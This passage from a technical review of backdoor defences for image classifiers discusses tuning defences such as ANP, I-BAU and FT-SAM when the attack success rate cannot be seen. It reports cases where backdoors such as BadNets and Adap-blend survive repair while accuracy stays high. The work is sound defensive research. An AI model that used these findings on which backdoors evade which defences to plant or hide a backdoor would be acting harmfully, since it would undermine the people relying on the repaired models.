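Across ten runs per defence, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences. Each run used BadNets on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Small differences between methods in a single run therefore mean little. The worse problem for a defender is that two repairs with the same accuracy can leave very different ASRs.

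### Tuning without seeing the attack success rate

Abad and colleagues obtained these poor results using default settings, which they consider the only fair and realistic choice. They say that they probably underestimated several defences as a result.

Anyone who saw a repaired ImageNet network score 1% accuracy would discard it and try a lower learning rate or fewer rounds, so that figure reflects a bad configuration more than a limit of I-BAU. But gentler settings may leave the backdoor in place, and a defender would not notice because accuracy stays high. On Tiny ImageNet, Wei and colleagues ran I-BAU on a PreAct-ResNet18 with a low learning rate of 0.0001. The network lost fewer than four points of accuracy, but BadNets still had an ASR of 98.31%.

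Tuning a method to avoid the second failure requires the attack success rate (ASR), which a defender can't measure without the true trigger. The defender can therefore only compare settings using a substitute metric.

One substitute for the attacker's backdoor is a backdoor that the defender plants in another model, as Wu and Wang suggest for ANP. The risk is that settings that work on the planted backdoor may fail on the attacker's. In Xu and Koffas's results, ANP's default settings leave an ASR of about 1% or less on BadNets, Blend and WaNet, but Adap-blend still works on two thirds of images. A defender who tested only the first three attacks would have no reason to change the settings. A reconstructed trigger is another substitute, but it may not activate the attacker's backdoor in the same way.

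The third option is to repair the network until accuracy has fallen by a fixed amount. This rule would have helped with I-BAU on BadNets, where accuracy had fallen by only half a point, so the defender would have continued. With ANP on Adap-blend, it would not have helped, because accuracy had already fallen by six points and the ASR was still 67.73%.

Researchers can choose settings using the attack success rate (ASR), which defenders can't see, and this can bias results in a method's favor. BackdoorBench does this by default when it sets ANP's threshold. Wei and colleagues instead used a fixed threshold of 0.4, but they chose it because it gave better results than the recommended 0.2, which a defender might not have known. Published figures may therefore understate a repair if they use untuned defaults, or overstate it if the settings were chosen by ASR.

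Abad and colleagues recommend giving every defence the same tuning effort. This makes a comparison fairer, but it reflects a real repair only if the tuning uses clean data alone. Xu and Koffas found that FT-SAM's default schedule lowered accuracy on their ImageNet subset to 46.5%, so they shortened it to 25 epochs, which kept accuracy above 75%. A defender could have made the same change, but would have seen only the improvement in accuracy, not the effect on the ASR. With the shorter schedule, the ASR fell below 3% on five of the eight earlier attacks they tested on this subset, but stayed at 76% or higher on the other three. They don't report whether the full schedule would have removed those three backdoors.
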